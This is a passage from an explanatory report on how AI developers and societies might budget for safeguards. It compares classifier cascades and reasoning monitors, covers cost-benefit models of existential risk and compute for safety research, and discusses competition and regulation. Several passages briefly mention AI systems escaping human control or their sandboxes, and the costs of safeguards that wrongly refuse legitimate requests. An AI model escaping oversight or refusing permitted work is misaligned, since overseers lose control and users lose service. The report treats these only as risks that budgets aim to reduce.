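| Probe to cascade | $0.35m | 10 points | $3.5m |
| Cascade to monitor | $1.65m | 6 points | $27.5m |

The cascade is therefore the best choice for any loss between $3.5 million and $27.5 million. If courts, fines or contracts made the developer pay for 58% of the external harm, its own loss would reach $27.5 million and it would buy the monitor.

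Reducing the monitor's compute overhead can have the same effect. At a loss of $10 million, the monitor prevents $0.6 million more of the developer's expected losses than the cascade does, so the developer would pay a total of up to $1.25 million for it. Refusals and delay cost $0.3 million, leaving $0.95 million for compute, or 9.5% overhead. Anthropic's cut from 23.7% to about 1% was much larger than the one needed here, but overhead is harder to reduce for a monitor that reasons about everything.

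Liability and engineering can also share the work:

| Share of external harm the developer pays for | Highest overhead at which it buys the monitor |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% |
| 22%, as in the earlier comparison of lawsuits and fines | 13.5% |
| 40% | 16.7% |
| 58% | 20% |

However, the developer has little reason to begin this engineering. If it halved the monitor's overhead to just under 9.5% and switched to it, it would save almost nothing, while outsiders' expected losses would fall by $1.8 million a year. A government or a group of developers could therefore do a lot of good by paying for research into monitors with lower overhead.

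A break-even point from one product may not apply to another. *StopLoss* (2026) tested a monitor that saves money by stopping software agents that are likely to fail. In one of four settings, the saving disappeared once the monitor cost 3.83 times its original price. In two others, it still saved money at ten times the price. In the fourth, it never stopped an agent, so it only increased the total cost.

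### Why fixed options differ from a smooth curve

A smooth Gordon–Loeb curve fits these options fairly well. If $300,000 halves the risk, the Class I curve with β = 1 gives a 13% chance of an incident at the cascade's cost and 5% at the monitor's. The best budget on that curve is about $795,000 for the developer and $1.89 million for society, but no available safeguard costs either amount. The curve gives only an approximate budget, so the developer still has to compare the total costs of the available safeguards.

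If the developer's own loss doubled to $20 million, its budget would rise to $1.25 million under the curve. With fixed options, the developer would keep the cascade and spend $0.65 million until the loss passed $27.5 million, when its spending would jump to $2.3 million.

For the same reason, a developer may not underspend even when some of the harm falls on outsiders. If outsiders stood to lose $15 million instead of $30 million, the total loss would be $25 million and the cascade would be best for everyone, which is the situation Dourado described.

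The 37% ceiling can fail too. If the monitor were the only safeguard available, buying it would reduce the developer's total cost from $4.0 million to $2.7 million, even though the monitor costs 57.5% of the expected loss. A developer whose budget exceeds the ceiling should therefore look for a cheaper safeguard, but reject the budget only if one exists.

Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*, studied a planned Japanese scheme that awards companies three, four or five stars for meeting fixed levels of security. In their model, a company that wants a rating spends only the minimum needed to get it. With their main set of invented figures, companies move from three stars to four once about 66% of the market has adopted the scheme. When they cut the cost of three stars from 60,000 to 50,000, companies never moved up, because the extra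 cost of four stars had grown. They call this the "checkbox compliance trap". A customer that accepts any AI product with "a classifier" could create the same trap, since a supplier with the cheapest classifier would gain no sales by improving it.

When all the options for a safeguard are bad, a developer can sometimes do better by applying only part of one. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a safeguard for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. The safeguard protects only the field that sets a repair's urgency, because a mistake there could destroy a $50,000 machine, while mistakes in other fields cost roughly $100 to $2,000.

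Suppose the hypothetical company runs the monitor only on the 20% of its traffic where the agent can move money, and runs the cascade on the rest. If that 20% accounts for 80% of the extra risk the monitor would remove, this works better than any of the original options.

| Option | Safeguard cost | Yearly chance of an incident | Developer's total | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade on everything | $0.65m | 10% | $1.65m | $4.65m |
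| Monitor on everything | $2.3m | 4% | $2.7m | $3.9m |
| Monitor on the riskiest fifth | $0.98m | 5.2% | **$1.50m** | **$3.06m** |

The same option is now best for both the developer and society, without a new law or a cheaper monitor. The mixed option beats the cascade for the developer as long as the risky fifth accounts for more than 55% of that extra risk. The mixed option would do worse if attackers learned to attack through the other four-fifths.

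### Changing one estimate at a time

HM Treasury asks officials to calculate at least the "switching values" of their preferred option, or how far an estimate can move before the option stops being worthwhile. Its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) includes a project with a £2 million initial cost that stays worthwhile until that cost reaches £2.582 million. The table gives switching values for the original four options.

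| Estimate | Value used | Developer drops the cascade if it is | Society drops the monitor if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per incident | $10m (developer), $40m (everyone) | Below $3.5m or above $27.5m | Below $27.5m |
| Chance with no safeguard, others in proportion | 40% | Below 14% | Below 27.5% |
| Chance with the cascade | 10% | Above 16.5% | Below 8.1% |
| Chance with the monitor | 4% | No value | Above 5.9% |
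| Cascade's compute | $0.5m | Above $1.15m | No value |
| Monitor's compute | $2.0m | Below $0.95m | Above $2.75m |

The developer would choose the cascade however well the monitor worked, because even a perfect monitor would cost it $2.3 million, more than the cascade's total of $1.65 million. The best choice for society is less certain, because it depends on a small difference between two probabilities that nobody can measure well. If staff contained 90% of the failures the monitor caught in time, instead of 96.5%, the chance of an incident would rise to about 6.5% and the cascade would be better for everyone.

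Better evidence about those chances will be hard to get, because a single company would probably have no incidents in a year with either safeguard. A hundred similar companies would have about ten incidents in a year with the cascade and four with the monitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use a key challenge for policymakers.

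The estimates may also all be wrong in the same direction. HM Treasury warns that planners tend to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits, and tells them to correct for this using their past errors. Suppose every safeguard costs a fifth more than planned and removes a fifth less risk. The developer still prefers the cascade, at $2.38 million against $2.76 million for the probe. For society, the cascade is now slightly better than the monitor, at $7.18 million against $7.24 million.

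### Changing all the estimates together

*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for varying all the uncertain estimates at once. The researchers asked whether a company's security team would save money by using language models to handle alerts. They drew the estimates at random 10,000 times, using Beta distributions for shares, which must lie between 0 and 1, and Gamma distributions for amounts that can't be negative. They then calculated how often the investment paid off and how much it lost in the worst tenth of cases.

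They had no evidence about which estimates were less certain, so they gave them all the same relative uncertainty (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and repeated the exercise at 5%, 15%, 25% and 35%. The table applies those distributions to every cost, loss and chance in the invented budget. Its figures come from a formula that approximates what a simulation would give.

| Relative uncertainty | Cascade beats monitor for the developer | Monitor beats cascade for everyone |
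|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 15% | Over 99% | 83% |
| 25% | 96% | 70% |
| 35% | 89% | 62% |

The average totals don't change because the draws are independent, so a developer that cares only about averages should keep its original choice. It does learn how much to trust that choice. At 25% uncertainty, a regulator that required the monitor would have roughly a 30% chance of being wrong, which might justify paying for a trial first.

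Independence is also the weakest assumption. If the company has underestimated its attackers, its estimates of the chance of an incident are probably too low for every option, and the monitor's advantage is larger than the table shows. A company that suspects this should draw one number for attacker strength and use it to scale every option's chance of an incident.

Casoria and colleagues found that most of the investments they simulated did not reliably pay off. The model's accuracy and how much work it could do unsupervised mattered much more than its price. They calculated that investing in their most accurate rented model, used without human review, would pay off only if a missed attack led to a $10.22 million breach less than once in about seven years.

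### Signs of a wrong budget

A budget is probably too high if nobody can say how much more the chosen safeguard prevents than the next cheaper one. If nobody reads the alerts, the company has probably divided its money badly.

A response team that can handle an ordinary week may be too small for the worst one. If one flaw makes hundreds of agents fail at once, the team may be able to contain only the first few. As *R-BED* points out, the safeguard then lowers the average loss but not the largest, so the company should test its response with a simulated burst of alerts.

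The clearest sign that the budget is too low is that incidents or near misses happen more often than it assumed. Another sign is that external harm is entered as zero because nobody estimated it. Entering the cost of false refusals as zero pushes the budget too high, because it makes strict safeguards look cheaper than they are.

### When to reopen the budget

The University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) reports that Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou recommend updating estimates of the chance of an attack, the potential loss and the effectiveness of spending as conditions change. In the invented budget, any of the first four events below would change the developer's choice.

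| Event | Changed estimate | Cascade's total for the developer | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model refuses more attacks by itself | Chance with no safeguard falls to 12%, others in proportion | $0.95m | Probe, $0.90m |
| The agent gets permission to make larger payments | Developer's loss rises to $30m | $3.65m | Monitor, $3.50m |
| The price of the monitor's compute falls | Monitor's compute falls to $0.9m | $1.65m | Monitor, $1.60m |
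| Traffic triples but the danger doesn't grow | All safeguard costs triple | $2.95m | Probe, $2.90m |
| One incident | Chance with the cascade rises to 13.6% | $2.01m | Cascade |

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, has a similar list of triggers for new risk assessments: further training, new tools, more inference compute, new uses, and serious incidents or near misses, even those involving another company's similar model. If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. A developer should also reopen its safeguard budget before the release, because a new permission can make the old safeguard inadequate as soon as it takes effect.

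*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that developers also write down the conditions under which their argument for a system's safety stops holding. In a budget, the break-even points can mark those conditions. The invented company could record that its choice of the cascade holds while its own loss is between $3.5 million and $27.5 million, the monitor's compute costs more than $0.95 million, and traffic is less than about 2.9 times its present level. Staff could then check those limits without repeating the whole analysis.

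Some changes are hard to notice, so the company also needs a fixed date for review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a plan to reassess a model when its capabilities rise noticeably, because by then the rise may be too large for the existing protections. The EU code requires an update at least every six months for a provider's most capable models, with some exceptions.

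The company should review the budget after an incident but may not need to change it, since even a correct estimate of 10% a year means one incident a decade on average. Suppose the company was 90% confident that the yearly chance of an incident with the cascade was 8%, and 10% confident that it was 28%. An incident in the first year would raise its average estimate from 10% to 13.6%, and the cascade would still be the cheapest option. A second incident the next year would raise the estimate to 19.5% and the cascade's total to $2.6 million, more than the probe's $2.3 million. Before switching, the company would have to find out whether the cascade had failed or attacks had become more dangerous, because more dangerous attacks would also raise the probe's total.

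## Budgets when the risk is catastrophic

A developer can estimate the cost of a faulty payment or a stolen database from past cases, but it has none for an AI system that helps someone make a pandemic virus or escapes human control. A budget based only on the developer's own losses also leaves out most of the harm, because a company can't lose more than it owns and no court or insurer could cover the rest if very many people died.

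The probability is also in dispute. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones starts from 1%, while another calculation described below starts from 75%. Expected loss is proportional to probability, so the higher figure makes it 75 times as large.

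Experience can't settle this dispute in time. Ten years without a catastrophe would only rule out, at 95% confidence, an annual risk above 26%. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that risk assessments must look ahead because a single failure could be irreversible.

A loss that only bankrupts the firm causes a milder problem. Suppose a firm worth $50 million has a 1% chance of bankruptcy each year from an AI incident, and could remove that risk for $1 million a year. Its expected loss is $500,000 a year, which is less than the safeguard costs, so a firm using the expected-loss method would not buy the safeguard. But without it, the firm has only about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years. An investor with shares in a hundred such firms can accept those odds more easily than a founder who has only one.

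### What a whole society should spend

Jones avoids the problem of limited assets by asking what a society should spend to protect its own members. In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption, c, and spending to reduce the risk, x. After a period of perhaps ten years, a catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(x). The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

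where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts the future. The best x is the point where giving up another dollar of consumption costs as much satisfaction as the better chance of survival adds:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

This is the Gordon–Loeb rule with a life in place of the company's loss. If s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the condition becomes

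s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption.

For a low case, Jones takes a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, which means that 1% more spending removes a ten-thousandth of the risk:

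0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Society should then spend just under 1.8% of its income on reducing the risk.

Jones's fuller version adds a curve showing how the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and a full year's GDP removes half of that removable part. A year's GDP thus cuts the risk only from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones points out in slides from August 2025. Even so, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. It falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if people also value one future generation as large as the present one.

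Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was justified in 65.1% of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33.1%. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones.

### The weakest input

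Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety work reduces the chance of extinction. The 0.01 in the low case is a guess, and if the true figure were 0.001, the same calculation would justify spending only 0.18% of income. Jones wrote in a January 2025 draft that spending at least 1.8% was "likely optimal", but had changed this to "could be optimal" by March.

The table uses the fuller model and varies only the effectiveness of spending. Jones reports the results for 20%, 50% and 80%, and the other rows come from the same equation.

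| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Best yearly budget, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0% |
| 16% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 15.8% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 99% | 6.9% |

As in the Gordon–Loeb model, the best budget is smaller at both extremes of effectiveness. It changes most sharply at the top of the table, where a difference of one percentage point in effectiveness moves it between zero and about $500 billion a year. Jones treats every effectiveness from 0% to 99% as equally likely in the simulations. Someone who thinks spending a year's GDP would probably remove less than 15% of the removable risk would find far fewer cases in which spending 1% of GDP is justified.

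*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence (one far more capable than people, with goals they did not intend) would harm humans, without examining its incentives to help or harm them. If there were an even chance that it would leave people unharmed, the baseline risk would halve and the best budget would fall from 15.8% to 8.3% of GDP. This objection doesn't apply to Jones's other scenario, in which people use AI to design a deadly virus.

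The model also assumes that reducing the risk costs only money. If doing so means slowing AI down, people may lose medical advances that would have saved their lives. In an earlier thought experiment, Jones asked what one-time chance of AI killing everyone a society would accept in return for 10% annual economic growth. A fairly cautious society would accept a 2% chance at most. If AI also halved death rates, the same society might accept a 25% chance.

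Jones's comparison with Covid-19 supports spending something, but is weak evidence for how much. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP while limiting a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Using similar methods, Jones and two colleagues had earlier found that society would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. The gap could mean that the country did too little, that its measures worked badly, or that the method overstates what people will pay.

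### Fixed shares and risk ceilings

Jones suggests a tax on AI chips as one way for society to fund safety research. Other proposals and pledges specify what share of a laboratory's resources should go to safety. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

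The AI Futures Project proposes that US law require leading companies to use perhaps 70% of their compute for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research. The safety share would start at about 5%, low enough to do little damage if companies used it all to make models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions, so a company that passed off capability research as safety research would be giving that work to its competitors.

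A fixed share for safeguards is easier to check than an estimate of expected loss, but its size is largely a matter of judgement. The AI Futures Project also warns that a fixed share would slow development at the wrong time, because most of the delay would come while models are still relatively weak.

The group would prefer that the government cap each company's risk at very roughly 1% a month, with outside experts assessing that risk. A developer could then set its safeguard budget without putting a price on the catastrophe. Suppose the experts put a company's risk at 1.2% a month with a monitor that costs $5 million a month, and at 0.8% with one that costs $50 million. Under a 1% cap, the company would have to buy the second monitor or find another way to reduce its risk.

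The assessors would still have to estimate the disputed probability, and companies would press them for low estimates. A 1% ceiling is also extremely lenient by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules, for example, limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour.

### Dividing a laboratory's compute

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where extra compute for safety research should come from. The model has one laboratory, which at full speed uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. After 18 months, its AI has progressed from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually every intellectual task. The danger during this period is a permanent loss of human control:

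danger per month = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger from using models of a given capability, and k is the danger from training more capable ones. Both depend on how capable the models are. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves all later danger. Slower progress prolongs exposure to h but gives researchers more time to build up S.

Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Tripling that share from 5% to 15% therefore speeds up safety learning by only about 37%. A regulator chooses the shares that minimise the chance of catastrophe, provided that customers lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months and no stage of progress arrives more than 12 months late.

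In the table, customers give up all the extra compute, so capability research keeps its 50% and nothing is delayed.

| Policy | Share for safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| One constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Early safety research does the most good because it protects against nearly all the danger still to come. Customers also give up less, since the laboratory has less compute and weaker models to offer them then. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-stage policy cuts it to 14%.

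These results follow from the numbers Gan put into the model and are not estimates of the real risk. The 75% comes from an illustration by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%, a figure from the same illustration. Gan therefore assumes that safety research works well but, like Jones, has no measurement of how well it works.

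The baseline also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. In a version where it continues, a constant safety share of 14.5% cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 99.98% to 99.25%. In another version, safety research is less productive, carries over poorly to stronger models and speeds up capability research. The same share cuts the risk there from 98.6% to 98.1%.

### When customers are the cheaper source

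Taking compute from customers reduces their services immediately. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when the laboratory finishes that research and can give the freed compute to customers. Gan compares how much danger each option removes per unit of services lost.

In the baseline, customers are the better source of compute for extra safety research if they can use more than 63.5% of the laboratory's compute once the research is finished. If they can use all the compute that this frees, their share rises from 45% to 95%, and the compute for the extra safety research should come from them. If they can use none of it, their share stays at 45%, and some of the compute should come from capability research too.

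Whether a developer should take compute for safeguards from research or from customers can depend on how much of its compute goes to research. Above a share of about 64%, cutting research causes so little delay that research is the better source, however much compute customers could use. Anthropic's filing for its share sale implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal work, so the research share could be below 64%. If it is above 64%, Anthropic should slow its capability research before taking compute from customers.

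At the baseline budget, when compute goes to safety matters much more than which activities give it up. Letting the safety share vary across twelve stages, instead of holding it constant, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 6.7 percentage points. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers it by at most another 0.9 points. But if research starts with 65% of compute and customers can't use the compute freed by cutting it, allowing those cuts lowers the chance of catastrophe by 8.5 points.

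### What this means for deployment safeguards

Safety research produces knowledge that can protect every later model, while a deployment safeguard such as a classifier protects only the traffic it checks. Gan's 14.8% is a share of the laboratory's compute for research, so a developer can't use it as a target for classifier overhead. Jones's 1% of GDP covers anything that reduces the risk, and doesn't show how to divide the money between research and deployment safeguards.

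Research and deployment safeguards compete for compute. Suppose the laboratory in Gan's constant-share example also monitors all its customers' traffic without cutting their services any further.

| Monitor's overhead | Compute left for safety research | Share of all danger the monitor must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 14.8% | None |
| 1% | 14.4% | About 1.4% |
| 20% | 7.7% | About 27% |

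The last column is an approximation from Gan's results. In Gan's baseline, half the danger comes from training, which a monitor on customer traffic can't make safer. The monitor with 20% overhead would therefore have to remove more than half of the danger from models in use. For the one with 1% overhead, removing less than 3% of it would be enough. Reducing a monitor's overhead also frees compute for safety research.

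Jones's value of life can be used to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost to society, but the test is very easy to pass. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A monitor that costs $100 million a year would be worth buying if it lowered the yearly chance of everyone dying by one in 34 million. Nobody can measure a change that small, so a useless monitor could pass as easily as a good one if its seller claimed a tiny effect.

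A developer can still compare safeguards by how much each dollar reduces the dangers it can test for, such as models helping people make pathogens or agents escaping their sandboxes.

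## Competition, and who in the supply chain pays

The budgets so far leave out competition, which can raise or lower safeguard spending. A bank may choose the chatbot that makes fewer costly mistakes, or the one that reached the market three months earlier.

### One provider and several deployers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one provider that sells a language model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The companies act in this order:

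1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. The provider bargains with each deployer over the access fee.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell.

Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the deployer money. Its cost per booking is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

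where a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, k is the deployer's own safety training and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general examples help a travel agency less than the agency's own. The provider pays for no accidents, but it can charge more for a safer model.

If the provider has done only basic training (n = 1), the accident cost is b/(k + 1)^β, which is Gordon and Loeb's Class I curve. A deployer adds training until another batch of examples costs as much as it saves. That brings the total behind its product, k + n^ρ, to

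k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

| Letter | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Accident cost per booking with only basic training | $4 |
| A | Yearly profit the deployer loses if its cost per booking rises by $1 | $1 million |
| λ | Cost of one batch of safety examples | $10,000 |
| β | How fast accidents fall as examples accumulate | 1 (doubling the examples halves the cost) |

With these values, k_m is the square root of 4 × 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or 20 batches. If the provider's training is worth 8 batches to the deployer, the deployer adds the remaining 12. If it is worth 25, the deployer adds none.

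### Why competing deployers spend more than suits them as a group

Competition enters the model through A. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can cut its price and take customers from rivals. The deployer counts those sales as a gain, but the industry gains nothing from them. The table starts from two deployers at 20 batches each and applies Tsoy's formulas to larger numbers of rivals selling similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical).

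| Deployers | Training behind each product | Best for industry profit | Best for profit plus customers' gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 15.5 | 21.4 |
| 5 | 16 | 8.3 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 4.7 | 10.6 |

As rivals enter, each deployer sells less, so it has less to gain from preventing accidents and does less safety training. But the amount it does exceeds what would be best for the industry as a whole, by a margin that grows with the number of rivals. Ten deployers that could agree on a budget would cut their safety training by more than half.

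### Why the provider may spend too little

The provider's training helps every deployer at once, but the provider receives only part of the benefit. Suppose there are ten deployers, each pays a flat subscription, and the provider gets half of any gain through bargaining. Let ρ be 0.5, so that 25 of the provider's batches are worth 5 of a deployer's own, and suppose each batch costs the provider $10,000 too.

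The provider would stop at 6.25 batches, worth 2.5 to each deployer. Going on to 25 batches would cost it another $187,500 and save the deployers $250,000. Together, the provider and deployers would be $62,500 better off, but the provider would get back only $125,000 in higher fees.

As long as deployers top up the training themselves, this shortfall wastes money without making products less safe, because each product still ends up with 12.5 batches. It lowers safety only when the provider does so much training that deployers stop adding their own.

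The type of fee also affects how much training the provider does. A per-token charge raises the deployer's cost per sale, so the deployer sells less. In this example, paying the provider an extra dollar through a per-token charge costs the deployer about $1.52, and the provider would do only 2.7 batches of training.

### Standards, audits, fines and subsidies

The next table applies Tsoy's results to the same ten deployers.

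| Policy | Provider's training | Training behind each product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| Each deployer's product must reach 16 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Auditors require 25 from the provider | 25 | 12.5 |
| Fines double the cost of accidents | 6.25 | 17.7 |
| Government pays half the deployers' training costs | 1.6 | 17.7 |
| Government pays half the provider's training costs | 25 | 12.5 |

A minimum standard for deployers has no effect below 12.5 batches, because they already do that much. A standard of 16 batches costs each deployer $35,000. It also cuts each deployer's accident costs by about $18,000, but competition passes most of that saving to customers as lower prices. If a standard is too strict, deployers may stop using the model.

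Auditing the provider makes safety cheaper, but here it wouldn't make products safer unless auditors required more than 156 batches, because up to that point deployers do less themselves. A subsidy to the provider has the same limit. A regulator that wants safer products should therefore find out who does the last of the safety work and aim its policy there.

Fines and subsidies to deployers both raise safety in this example. Fines need no public money but reduce profits, which could slow AI adoption. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, so a real standard would probably achieve less.

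Tsoy's main welfare measure counts profits and what customers gain from the product, but leaves out the harm accidents do to customers, which an appendix adds. If that uncompensated harm equals the deployer's own accident cost, and enough training could eliminate it, the best level for ten deployers rises from 10.6 to 14.7 batches. If the harm is three times as large, the best level is 20.5. In both cases, 12.5 batches, which looks excessive under the main measure, is too few. Tsoy also excludes catastrophes, so the model is more useful for a chatbot that gives bad advice than for one that could help make a weapon.

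### When a weak standard backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak safety standard for deployers can make products less safe. Their basic model has one provider and one deployer, who agree how to share revenue before either invests. The provider builds the product to some level of safety, and the deployer adds more. Revenue rises with safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table uses their example with revenue shared equally.

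| Standard | Provider adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a standard, the provider knows that any safety it leaves out will be missing from the final product. A standard of 0.49 forces the deployer to make up any shortfall, so the provider can stop paying for safety and keep half the revenue. A standard of 0.38 would be worse, because final safety would fall to 0.38.

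The standards in the last row leave both companies better off. Each benefits from the other's safety work but can't trust the other to do more than is in its own interest, and making the standards law removes that doubt. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Tsoy's model changes two assumptions, and either change is enough to prevent the backfiring effect. First, training costs the same per batch however much a deployer buys, so deployers already make up for anything the provider leaves out, and a weak standard changes nothing. Second, the companies bargain over fees after the provider has invested, so a provider that leaves more work to deployers earns less.

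Real contracts fall between Tsoy's model and Laufer's. Providers revise prices when they release new AI models, as in Tsoy's model, but a deployer on a long fixed-price contract is closer to the case in Laufer's. That deployer should write the provider's safety level into the contract. A regulator that doesn't know which case applies would do better to set standards for both the provider and the deployer.

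### The racing argument

In Tsoy's model, adding a second provider lowers fees but leaves safety training unchanged. The companies in the model compete on cost, and none gains by being early to market. The model therefore doesn't address the racing argument, which is that a company that slows down for safety loses the market to one that doesn't.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed of development, from zero to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's.

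In this invented case, a firm's profit grows at 50% a year from its own full-speed progress and shrinks at 30% a year from its rival's. Safety advances at half that speed, and investors discount future profits at 30% a year. The firms start level with each other and with safety, and the danger is constant whenever they are ahead of safety.

| Yearly rate of disaster when ahead of safety | Value of each firm if both race | Value if both keep pace with safety |
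|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 years of current profit | 5 years |
| 10% | 5 years | 5 years |
| 15% | 4 years | 5 years |
| 30% | 2.5 years | 5 years |

At 15%, both firms would be better off slowing down together. But if one keeps racing, the other gains no safety by stopping, because the danger depends on the more advanced firm. A firm that stopped for good would be worth 1.3 years of profit, compared with 4 if it kept racing.

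Fudenberg and Koh find three possible outcomes. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing does not last, because a firm in the lead would rather stop and wait. In between, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, since one could build up a lead before its rival noticed. This is a reason to let outside evaluators see unreleased models.

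The firms in this model care only about their own profits. At 5% a year both prefer to race, so they would have no reason to sign an agreement to slow down, even if the disaster would also kill millions of people.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three further causes of racing: a firm's impatience, its disregard for the danger it creates for rivals, and the contest for the market. It also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry's resources among more firms leads them to put more weight on speed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more readily when they were behind, and their choices depended on what the opponent had just done. A laboratory game is weak evidence about companies with boards and lawyers, but it suggests that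 the company in second place may need closer monitoring than the leader.

AI developers are under heavy commercial pressure. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and that they need steadily better models to justify those valuations. Goldman Sachs expects more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years, which the leading companies will have to turn into profit. Customers can also switch to cheaper models with downloadable weights.

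A company can still slow down alone for a while, at least just after a serious incident, as OpenAI did with its pauses. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's effort was genuine but said how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### Who pays for a safeguard

How much a safeguard hurts a company in competition depends on whether its rivals must adopt it too. The next table shows what share of a per-sale cost, such as a classifier's compute, a company passes on in its price. It uses Tsoy's equations for demand and competition and assumes products are as similar as before.

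| Competing companies | Share passed on if all bear the cost | Share passed on if only one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 40% |
| 10 | 89% | 24% |

If ten companies all add a check that costs one cent per conversation, customers pay about 0.9 cents of it. If only one of them adds the check, it can raise its price by about a quarter of a cent and still loses some customers. Companies should therefore object much less to a requirement that covers all of them than to adding the same check alone.

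OpenAI has said that it won't bill customers for the 20% overhead of its research monitoring. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson told The Register that the cost reflects internal research. The promise probably costs OpenAI little. Serving another customer doesn't make research monitoring more expensive, so in a standard pricing model the cost of monitoring doesn't change the most profitable price.

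For now, the money for OpenAI's monitoring comes largely from investors, because the company doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030. When chips are scarce, customers also wait longer for better models or face tighter usage limits. Over several years, prices have to cover research costs, including monitoring, for the company to survive.

A provider can also pass costs down the supply chain. Tsoy finds that if a court or regulator moved some existing accident costs from deployers to the provider, access fees would rise to match, and profits and safety spending would stay the same. But making the provider pay for harm that nobody paid for before gives the provider and deployers more reason to prevent accidents, unless the new cost makes the product much less profitable.

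### Agreements to slow down, and antitrust law

If each company would slow down provided its rivals did, they could agree to slow down together. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint slowdown limits what customers can buy.

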